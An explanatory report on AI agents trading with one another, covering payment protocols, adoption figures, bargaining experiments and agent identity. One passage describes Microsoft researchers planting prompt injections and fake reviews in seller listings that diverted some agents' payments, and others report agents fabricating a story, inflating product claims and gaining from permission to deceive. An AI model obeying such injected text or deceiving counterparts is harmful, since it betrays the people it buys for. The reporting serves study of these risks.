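# Agent-to-Agent Economies: Identity, Responsibility and Human Override When AI Agents Trade and Act Together

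## What an agent-to-agent economy is

An agent-to-agent economy is a set of markets in which AI agents buy, sell, negotiate and hire on behalf of people and firms, often dealing with other AI agents. An AI agent here is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as purchases, with little human direction. In a Harvard lecture, *Synthetic Agents, Real Money*, Wagman (2026) expected agents to search, negotiate, invest and make payments for individuals and businesses, and warned of fraud, market manipulation and a concentration of economic power in data-driven platforms.

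*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model combined with a conventional program that keeps the model running over time and on task. In more complex systems, a coordinating program splits a job into pieces, passes them to other agents, checks the results and combines them into one action or recommendation.

An agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and an operator, the company that runs it and can change or stop it. If someone asks one of OpenAI's "dots" (always-on personal agents) to buy a kettle, that person is the principal and OpenAI is the operator. An airline that runs its own selling agent is both.

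### Ana's trip

Ana gives her agent $2,000 and asks it to book a week in Lisbon. The agent buys travel insurance from a website, using the same form as any other customer. It then hires two specialist agents from other companies: a flight agent, which may spend up to $900 on one return ticket, and a hotel agent, which may spend up to $1,000. The flight agent deals with the airline's selling agent, which can ask about dates, offer a bundle and change the price.

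These relations differ, though people often call them all "agentic commerce". When Ana's agent buys the insurance, it gets the same page, price and terms as a human customer, and the insurer may not notice that the buyer is an agent. When the flight agent deals with the selling agent, both sides are software that adapts to the other, so the outcome depends on how the two interact. Hiring a sub-agent (an agent that another agent creates or hires for part of a task) transfers authority as well as money, so the flight agent acts for Ana even though she has never heard of it or the company that runs it.

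Working systems for this kind of hiring already exist. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents on a public registry, describes two ways a client can pay an agent for a job. The client can send the money straight to the agent's wallet or put it into escrow, a shared pot from which a program later pays the agent that did the work.

Agents might also trade things that people seldom bother to trade. In a scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, two travellers' agents try to book the same room for the same night. The agents negotiate through a third agent, and the one that gives up the room receives a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

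Identity matters as soon as Ana's flight agent contacts the airline. The airline has to find out whether the agent represents a customer who can pay, and Ana's side has to find out whether the selling agent belongs to the airline or to a fraudster. Neither side can settle this through conversation alone, because any competent agent can say the right things.

Suppose the flight agent then buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. Ana may have phrased the request badly, her agent may have garbled it, the flight agent may have misread it, or the selling agent may have described the fare misleadingly. One bad ticket involves Ana and at least three companies, and somebody has to pay for it. Responsibility is even harder to assign when no single agent makes a mistake. If thousands of agents try to buy the same cheap seats in the same minute, their combined demand makes fares jump.

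Human override means any way for people to approve, limit, pause, stop or reverse what agents do. Ana could approve each purchase, set limits beforehand or try to cancel afterwards, but the agents' speed narrows her options. Tomašev and colleagues argue that because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, guardrails mostly have to be in place before trading starts.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found these problems in payments that agents already make. Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but the declaration is voluntary and most participants skip it. No person reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. The payments are too small to trigger nearly any alarm based on value, but there are so many that they trigger nearly every alarm based on count.

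### Signatures, credentials and access tokens

Most proposed remedies rely on a few ordinary internet security tools, including digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps the private key secret but publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message, such as "pay this airline $640", to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If somebody changes $640 to $6,400, the check fails. The check cannot establish who holds the key, or whether the signer was a person, an agent, or an agent that somebody had tricked.

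A credential fills part of that gap. It is a digitally signed statement about an agent or principal that others can check. For example, the operator of Ana's agent might sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to an agent it runs for an adult customer with a valid card. The airline can quickly verify the operator's signature, but it still has to decide whether to trust the operator, because the credential is only as reliable as the operator that issued it.

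An access token is a string of characters that a server issues after someone logs in or grants permission. Software then sends the token with each request. It is like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors until a certain day and works for whoever carries it. With a token, Ana's agent can read her calendar without learning her password. A thief who copies an ordinary token can also read her calendar until the token expires or someone cancels it early, which is called revocation.

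The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, is a simple example of how an agent uses a signature to pay. The agent requests something that costs money, such as a page of live flight data, and the server replies with a "payment required" code and a price. The agent signs an authorisation and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator then verifies the signature and submits the transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the dollar). *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes one scheme in which the buyer signs for an exact amount, and another in which the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Nobody can reverse an exact payment once it has gone through, so any refund is a new payment from the seller to the buyer.

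Every such transfer leaves a public record of which key signed it, so the traffic is easy to count. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the record does not show who controls the key, which makes the traffic hard to interpret.

### The sandbox economy

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents transact with one another. The name can mislead because a sandbox in programming is a sealed space for testing, and the researchers doubt that anyone could seal an agent economy completely and still get value from it. They sort these economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if people build it on purpose, and spontaneous if it grows as a by-product of many separate decisions to use agents. Its permeability is how much the agents' markets and the human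 economy can affect each other.

Intentional, impermeable economies are the easiest to picture because researchers build them. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), 100 agents run a simulated town for 26 simulated weeks, using money that exists only there. Because the economy is impermeable, a slump in the town doesn't put real people out of work. A ledger records each transaction, so the researchers can check that no money appears or vanishes.

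An intentional economy with permeable borders would be, for example, a market that a group of firms designs for agents, with its own currency that people can exchange for dollars under supervision. Tomašev and colleagues note that early proposals for AI sandboxes were intentional and permeable.

Economies that are both spontaneous and impermeable are hard to find. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes the closest example, an experiment in which researchers gave agents scarce resources and a need for energy to keep running, but no economic instructions. The agents began to produce, exchange and bargain over access to opportunities. The example fits only in part because, although the trade was spontaneous, the researchers had built the boundaries around it.

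Ana's trip belongs to the spontaneous and permeable kind. It is spontaneous because nobody designed the market as a whole, and permeable because her dollars buy a seat on a real aeroplane.

Tomašev and colleagues expect this combination by default, more because of coordination than technology. Permeability depends on everybody's choices together, so no single actor controls it. If one airline refuses to deal with agents, they will buy from its competitors. Sealing the market off, even partly, would need many parties to act at once. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully permeable, spontaneous sandbox would amount to agents taking part in the existing economy, but they keep the term "sandbox" because it makes the alternatives visible. They worry that the default allows contagion, in which a failure among agents, like the 2010 flash crash in share prices, spreads to the human economy.

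Events since 2025 support the description of the agent economy as permeable, because agents are spending people's ordinary money. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value moving through x402 was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). "Spontaneous" fits less well. Hodge lists four emerging payment standards, with Google, OpenAI and Stripe among their backers, and each was deliberately designed, though their combination was unplanned.

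An agent economy's importance to the wider economy depends on its size. Tomašev and colleagues say its insulation from the wider economy depends partly on the share of economic activity that runs through agents, and so far that share is tiny.

### Adoption by December 2026

In the United States, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them, according to Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026). Shopping statistics make it easy to confuse people who use AI for help with people who let it buy for them. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to American retail sites on Cyber Monday grew 91% in a year, but that figure counts people who click on a link in an AI service, most of whom presumably then do their own buying.

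Orders completed by AI agents are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, counts only purchases that an agent carries through from finding the product to paying for it. Between 26 and 30 November 2026, these orders ran at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. They averaged $218 over the 2026 season, against $98 for direct purchases. The multiple is probably so large mainly because the 2025 level was so low.

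Landymore (2026), citing the New York Times, reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. The comparison is rough because it sets one wallet in one year against the whole company in another, but no plausible correction would make the share large. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, described the technology as three months old and said that consumers who use it seem to come back.

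Consumers also have some reason to hold off. In a test Wahba describes, Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, and many agents failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Companies are going ahead anyway. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

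Software makes many small payments for data, computing power and the use of AI models. A developer puts an allowance of stablecoins into an agent's wallet, and the agent spends it as it works without asking for approval of each purchase. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents.

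Ling and colleagues examined nearly the same body of payments, 136.7 million of them worth $44.1 million, up to June 2026. They grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, for instance by a shared source of funds, and checked whether the money left the group. In 21% of the payments, a wallet provably paid itself or the money circled in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a linked group. Some of those may be legitimate internal bookkeeping by a company that manages many agents' wallets, but they are not evidence of independent customers. That left independent trade worth between $187,861, the sum that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue, and $20.3 million. Inflating the count is cheap because facilitators pay the transaction fees, which Ling and colleagues put at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

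Even genuine x402 payments may not come from agents, because a simple scheduled script leaves an identical trace. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left about $25.6 million. Hodge then looked for payers that behaved like agents, chiefly by making small payments of varying size, and judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder qualified, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge's own monthly figure, $5,000 to $11,000, is near the low end of that range. Hodge acknowledges that the test may well be too strict, because an agent that repeatedly pays one service the same price would look like a script. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a higher adjusted total, about $15 million since May 2025, but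 that estimate covers all x402 volume. The estimates differ widely, and all of them are small compared with the headline count.

Most of these payments go from a piece of software to a server with a fixed price, which is closer to Ana's insurance purchase than to her flight agent's dealings with the airline. Agents that hire or trade with other agents are rarer still. The only direct count comes from a little-known tracker, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*. Its undated running totals show 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents in all. These totals are weak evidence for an estimate, and the true figure could be much higher, because deals between agents that companies settle by card or invoice are not recorded on a blockchain.

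## How agents bargain with one another, and what experiments found

Few agents bargain with each other over real money yet, so most evidence of how they do it comes from experiments. These are easier to follow if you know the stages of a single deal.

### One deal, step by step

Ana's hotel agent has up to $1,000 to spend on a week in Lisbon. To find out what she wants, her own agent asks her a few questions and passes on the answers. If she forgets to mention that she is a light sleeper, the hotel agent can't take it into account when it bargains. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns this way. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted for about five minutes with Anthropic's model Claude about what they like to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves. The agent ordered pairs of these books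 the same way its person did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

Next, the hotel agent searches a directory for a partner, reads the hotels' descriptions and contacts a few of them. The search may miss the best hotel, and a description may be false even if nobody at the hotel meant to lie. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents rewrote the descriptions of software tools over many rounds, and buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty, but under all five seller models the descriptions came to promise more kinds of data than the vendors' originals. The gap between what the descriptions promised and the evidence the seller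 had seen varied about tenfold between models.

The agents then exchange offers and counteroffers. Suppose the hotel would accept as little as $700 for the week and Ana's side would pay up to $1,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and bargaining decides how they split the $300 difference, which economists call the surplus. Neither side knows the other's limit. An agent can reveal its own limit, fixate on the first number it hears or haggle for too long.

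*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents bargaining over supply contracts with a mathematical model of perfectly rational bargainers. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for the rational bargainers. Once the researchers penalized delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% for the rational bargainers. The size of that gap depends on how heavily the researchers penalized delay. For Ana, a few extra messages hardly matter unless someone else books the room in the meantime.

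An agent also has to know when to accept. In a transcript from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent had goods listed at $34.99 and three buyers whose opening offers were between $9.00 and $10.50. The agent immediately pursued the buyer who offered $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never learned that another buyer could pay $40.11. After training that rewarded good outcomes, an agent quoted the list price to all three buyers before it settled on one. The paper also describes standard language models as biased towards closing any deal rather than a good one.

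The last step is delivery, and the buyer often learns the quality of the purchase only after paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low quality. Seller ratings and warranties give a dishonest seller something to lose. No agent can check whether Ana's "quiet room" faces a tram line, so somebody has to ask her.

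Agents in general seem to have difficulty dealing with a counterpart that has its own aims. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goals. An airline's selling agent fits the second description.

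### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) went through these steps with real people and real goods. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025 Claude interviewed them, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace chat service. No person could step in once trading began. Afterwards, the participants met and exchanged the goods.

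Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

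Because chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, Anthropic could estimate what the better model was worth.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
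| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The mean price was $20.05, so the price gaps were 12% or 13%. In one example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates are less reliable than the deal counts because they cover only deals that happened. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, the estimates might overstate their advantage. A 12% gap on Ana's $900 flight budget would be about $110, but results from a market for used bikes don't show that the gap grows in proportion to the price.

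People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked them to rank the bundles. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku bundle, a split that chance could easily produce.

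This evidence is weaker than that on prices. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out that many noticed something, and the split is in the direction one would expect if they did. The bundles also contained different goods, so someone might reasonably prefer a lamp they had overpaid for. Still, the participants saw four outcomes side by side, and Ana will see only one. She can't complain about a bad price she doesn't recognise, whatever duty of loyalty her agent may owe her.

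Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the gap shrank to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, if anything, and aggressive sellers were no more likely to find a buyer.

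A null result from 69 people who chose their own instructions is not conclusive, and Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' performance. Project Swap is a better test because Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model mattered more than the instructions.

Some of the failures were odd. One agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Another made up a story about a recent house move while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog. The participants enjoyed the experiment anyway, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

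The participants were not typical customers, though. They were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the model, and they were trading with colleagues. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. An airline has more reason than a colleague to exploit a bargaining advantage.

A stronger model does not always bargain better. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that larger models did better within Google's Gemini series but found no consistent pattern across all the models it tested. Permission to deceive helped more reliably, generally raising buyers' scores and increasing the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 10.6 percentage points. An agent's advantage may therefore come partly from a willingness to lie. Yale researchers have since run 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to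 see which performs best, but Newsroom America's announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), names neither the models nor the winner.

### First offers and dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulates a market in which some sellers cheat. Assistant agents act for customers and can search, exchange messages and pay. Service agents act for restaurants or building contractors and can answer questions and send priced proposals. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the assistant has to ask which restaurants have both.

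The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer needs, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the desired items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who needs live music and pays $10 gains $12 at a suitable restaurant but loses the full $10 at one without live music.

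With an ordinary search tool, agents built on the leading commercial models did better than either picking at random among restaurants with the right menu or picking the cheapest of them without checking the amenities. When the researchers handed the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. So those agents could question sellers and choose well among a few good candidates, and much of their shortfall with the ordinary tool came from search.

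When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a handful of businesses, no matter how many were listed.

The agents also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. Across models, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias, in the contractor tests, but still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business's place in the search results mattered much less than the order in which proposals arrived. The leading models chose about evenly among identical businesses wherever they appeared on the list.

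Accepting the first offer harms the customer only if a better one would have arrived a moment later. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first and warn that businesses could gain more from faster replies than from better service. In Ana's case, a hotel with a fast server could beat a hotel with a better room. The researchers also suspect that the bias toward first offers explains some of the harm from long lists, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

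To test whether agents could be manipulated, the researchers planted false or hostile text in some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented customer reviews and scare stories about food poisoning at rivals. They also tried prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction so that the agent will obey it. In the strongest version, they wrote that there was an emergency and that agents must not contact the competitors.

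Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, though in the restaurant market the strongest injection led Gemini's agents to send the cheating business an average of 1.6 of three possible payments. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did far worse, with injections often diverting all their payments to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models.

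Resistance to manipulation depended more on a model's size and capability than on its age, since the two small open models were newer than GPT-4.1 but far easier to fool. The models that resisted manipulation still didn't wait for a second offer. Sonnet 4.5 resisted best and was among the quickest to accept. All those models date from 2025 or earlier, but later studies suggest that the problem persists. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) found that AI shopping agents still strongly favour whichever option comes first, though this bias concerns the order of options and may not be the same as impatience with slow sellers. *PriceBench* (2026), a test for booking agents, treats overcoming the first-proposal effect as a precondition for determining what a model prefers.

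Agents also have trouble in more formal markets. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when a bid meets an offer. Prices in such auctions usually settle near the level at which supply matches demand when the traders are human, but they settled less well with AI traders, and the models differed considerably from one another.

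### Exchange without economic instructions

In each of these experiments, the researchers gave the agents a market and told them to trade in it. Some experiments gave further instructions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tells every agent that it is a self-interested trader with no loyalty to others, so agents that bargain hard there are partly following instructions. *AI Agent Economics* was an attempt to find out what agents do without any such instructions.

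Each of its worlds runs for 25 days with six identical agents. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, uses 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and shuts down at zero. New energy comes only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. There are three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents can send messages, vote, stand for office and give one another energy.

In a trial world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred no energy. The 12 main worlds had puzzles, and agents made 86 transfers in 10 of them and none in the other two. The transfers averaged about 1.6 units, roughly half a day's upkeep. Of these, 34 went to agents that did not have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of those made up the shortfall. Agents also made loans and traded votes for access to puzzles.

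The researchers then changed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. Neither removing the standard instruction to survive nor replacing political words with neutral symbols made much difference. But when agents could carry on with no energy, transfers fell to one, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. Politics continued, with 36 promises of access to puzzles. The power to assign puzzles also mattered. Candidates made ten promises of access in the six worlds where the elected leader had that power, and none in the six where the leader had only a title.

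The researchers provided the scarce puzzles, the running costs, the means of transfer and an office worth winning, and the agents worked out what to do with them. This is good evidence that agents will exchange things without being told to if they have a reason and a means, but weak evidence that they would invent a market by themselves. Gifts, loans and election promises are very different from competition among sellers, and the models' training data presumably included examples of all three.

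What agents write about trade is even weaker evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, studied 122,438 posts on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post, about five days after its launch. Market activity was one of six main themes, which also included consciousness and security. But the researchers sorted the posts by title, and a title about a sale does not show that anyone bought anything. The agents also seldom went back and forth in their replies, as bargaining would require. Similarly, a search of the messages in *AI Agent Economics* found 169 apparent promises, but many proved to be requests or hypotheticals when the researchers checked them against the record of events.

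### What a fair agent market would have to measure

Customer satisfaction is a poor test of fairness if people can't tell that their agent did badly. The market's operator would need to compare the prices that different agents get for the same item. This comparison is most reliable when agents are assigned at random, as they were in Project Deal. In an ordinary market, wealthier customers may buy better agents and also shop for different things, which makes it hard to tell how much the agent affected the price. Comparing agents would also miss tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because every buyer would overpay whichever agent they used.

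The total value that a market creates is also worth measuring, and Bansal and colleagues do so by comparing their customers' results with the best possible ones. But the total can be high even when the split is unfair. If Ana would pay up to $1,000 for a room that the hotel would sell for $700, a sale at any price in between creates a $300 surplus, but at $950 she gets only $50 of it.

The market could test whether agents reward speed by shuffling the order in which identical offers reach an agent and counting how often the first one wins. It could also collect offers for a minute and release them together. That would stop sellers from competing on response time, although an agent might still favour whichever offer it read first.

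*A Cue's Hidden Price* proposes a way to measure sellers' influence in money. The researchers calculate how much more a seller can charge because of a marketing phrase before the agent switches to a rival. If an agent will pay up to $30 more for a hotel room because of a "bestseller" label, the label is worth $30. The paper cautions that these figures also depend on how sensitive the agent is to price, so a larger sum does not always mean the agent is more easily swayed by marketing.

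Markets need separate checks for the beginning and end of a deal. For the beginning, a market could ask a sample of people to rank some options themselves, as Project Swap did, and compare their rankings with their agents' choices. For the end, it could compare what sellers advertised with what they delivered, as *Toolflation* did with software tools.

Better rules might narrow the gaps between agents. Tomašev and colleagues, who worry that agent markets could deepen inequality, suggest auctions as a fair way to allocate resources. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with several formal methods of pairing participants. The results came closer to what the designers intended under "strategy-proof" rules, where nobody can gain by misstating what they want. Such rules should help people with weak agents, since they leave less room for clever bargaining.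 However, some models still reasoned better than others under the same rules, so even in a market with good rules, someone would have to keep checking whose agents do worse.

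## How an agent can be identified

Without some way to tell agents apart, the airline can't decide whether to sell to Ana's flight agent, and a market can't check whose agents do worse. The airline could ask a human customer for a passport, which connects a name to one body that stays much the same for years. An agent has no body, and its name could refer to several things that change at different speeds.

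### What the name refers to

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority it carries. For Ana's flight agent, these would be:

| Level | In Ana's case | How long it lasts | Typical identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The language model that the flight agent's company uses | Until its developer retrains it | A hash of the model's weights, or a model card |
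| Configured agent | The model plus the company's instructions and booking tools | A session or task, or longer if the agent keeps its memory | A hash of the instructions, or an "agent card" listing its abilities |
| Running process | One copy at work on one server | Until the process ends, often soon | A short-lived certificate |
| Delegated authority | Ana's permission to spend up to $900 on one return ticket | Until the permission ends | An access token or other signed grant |

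Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A model card is a document in which the developer describes the model's training data and test results, but it offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model being run is the one it describes.

The airline learns little about a particular deal from knowing which model the agent uses, because many businesses can run the same weights with different instructions. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent. An attacker can insert new instructions, steal credentials or misuse the agent's tools without changing the model.

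Suppose Ana's operator makes ten copies of her agent to search for flights, rooms and insurance at once. All ten have the same model and configuration, and each can get its own certificate. But if the operator also copies the agent's private key, every copy produces valid signatures under the same name, and the airline can't tell which one it dealt with. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the identity to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip that won't export it. Copying can also multiply the budget. If each copy has permission to spend $2,000, together they could spend $20,000 unless something tracks their combined spending.

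Suppose the operator moves Ana's agent to a new model overnight. Her permission and the agent's memory may carry over, but whether it is still the same agent depends on why someone is asking. The airline needs to connect the agent to last month's booking if it is settling a complaint, and needs to know that the model has changed if it is judging how the agent will behave tomorrow. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity that persists when credentials, software and servers change, with past events still attached to whichever identity acted at the time. The paper's own software only partly achieves this, and its record of past events is one of the gaps. Even a complete version would need to add a history of model changes to the persistent identity.

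Not every sub-agent needs a name. If Ana's agent starts a helper that compares baggage fees and shuts down seconds later, the helper doesn't need one, because the agent that started it can answer for it. Wang and colleagues make this argument about any computation that exists for a single request. But the flight agent needs its own identity and a link to the agent that hired it, because another company runs it and it may come back to the airline for many customers.

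Standards-writers are still working on these distinctions. Agent identity was a recurring theme at the 2026 San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that attendees discussed how loosely the field distinguishes a piece of software from one running instance of it. Flanagan also points out that a service often doesn't need all of this information. For example, an agent can prove that it may book a seat without revealing who gave it permission.

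### What the airline could check

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Each would let the airline check something quite different, though people tend to treat all three as "agent identity".

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as Ana or a company. Somebody authenticates the person, then connects that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to how number plates and registries connect cars to drivers. The airline might learn only that a real person answers for the flight agent, while an intermediary holds Ana's name and releases it in a legal dispute. Internet providers already do something similar when they identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation.

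Binding an agent to a person gives a business, such as an airline, someone to pursue and some evidence that the agent made a contract on that person's behalf. It doesn't settle who was at fault, and an agent could be linked to several parties, including an insurer that has agreed to cover its mistakes. The link can also break, for example if someone removes an identity label attached to a message.

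Certification covers claims about how an agent works. Before Ana's agent sends passport details to the flight agent, Ana might want a certificate that the flight agent deletes them after use. The airline might want to know which tools Ana's agent can use, or whether a person regularly reviews what it does.

A certificate is useful only if somebody can check the claim and does so. An auditor can look up which tools an agent has, but would struggle to establish that it will never break a safety rule. In website certification, the company TRUSTe, now TrustArc, claimed to verify sites' privacy policies, but Chan and colleagues report that it often made no checks. They also cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A seal that is easy to get is most attractive to businesses that customers would otherwise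 distrust.

An agent ID is a unique identifier for one agent instance, meaning one set-up with its own user, history, tools and memory. Certificates and bound identities can be attached to it. With an ID, an airline could recognise an agent that had reserved forty seats and let the reservations lapse, and could block it without blocking everyone who uses the same operator. An investigator could also connect sub-agents that each carried out one harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Ordinary access tokens don't allow this, because each is specific to one service and isn't linked to the agent's dealings elsewhere.

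IDs also create risks. Attackers can steal them, and could use a leaked log of what an agent did under its ID to pick out valuable targets. If attackers learn which websites the agent visits most, they can plant prompt injections there.

The more an airline stands to lose, the more identification it should ask an agent for. An agent ID may be enough if the airline takes full payment for a non-refundable ticket, but it has more reason to ask for a bound identity too if it lets agents hold seats without paying.

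### Who vouches for an identifier

A company that runs thousands of processes needs a way for its systems to recognise one another, and workload identities provide it. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard, a new process requests a credential from an identity service. The service checks facts about the process, such as which server and cloud account it runs on, and issues a certificate that soon expires. Other systems verify the certificate with the service's public key. Otsuka and colleagues rate this the most mature way to authenticate an agent.

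The company that runs the servers vouches for a workload identity, so the airline would have to trust the identity service of the flight agent's operator. Even then, the certificate shows only that a known program is running in the right place. If a malicious web page tricks the flight agent into booking the wrong week, the agent's certificate is still valid.

Signed web requests work better between strangers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website. The website checks the signature with OpenAI's published key, so an impostor can't pass as the agent just by copying its name. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, uses parts of the same signing standard to verify agents that sign their requests.

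Here the operator vouches for the agent, but the operator's signature does not show what Ana allowed the agent to do. If an operator uses one key for all its agents, someone who steals the key can impersonate any of them.

Cloud platforms such as Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud also issue agent identities and vouch for them. Google ties the credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that nobody can reuse stolen ones elsewhere. But an identity from one platform may be of little use on another. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors' products use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities.

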